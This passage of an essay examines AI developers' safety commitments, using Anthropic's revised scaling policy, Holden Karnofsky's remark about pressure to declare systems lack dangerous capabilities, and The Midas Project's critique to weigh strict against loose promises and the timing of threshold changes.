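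A strict promise can also distort the evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, says it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding a dangerous ability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result, but the banks that understated their risk estimates had a similar incentive. A looser promise with honest tests could be safer than a strict one that encourages a developer not to find dangerous abilities.

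Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, draws the opposite lesson. If a developer can drop a promise when it becomes hard to keep, the promise gives little protection in the situation it was written for. Anthropic's policy is an example. Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its security. Now it promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The verb is still "will", but the condition depends on Anthropic's own judgement of its lead, and in a close race the duty would never arise.

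The timing of a revision helps readers judge whether a developer is correcting a mistake or avoiding a commitment. A developer gains little if it raises a threshold a year before any model comes near it and publishes the research behind the change. If it raises the threshold in the same week that a model crosses it, readers have good reason to be suspicious, even if the developer's explanation is true. The developer could reduce that suspicion by applying the old threshold to the current model and the new one only to later models.
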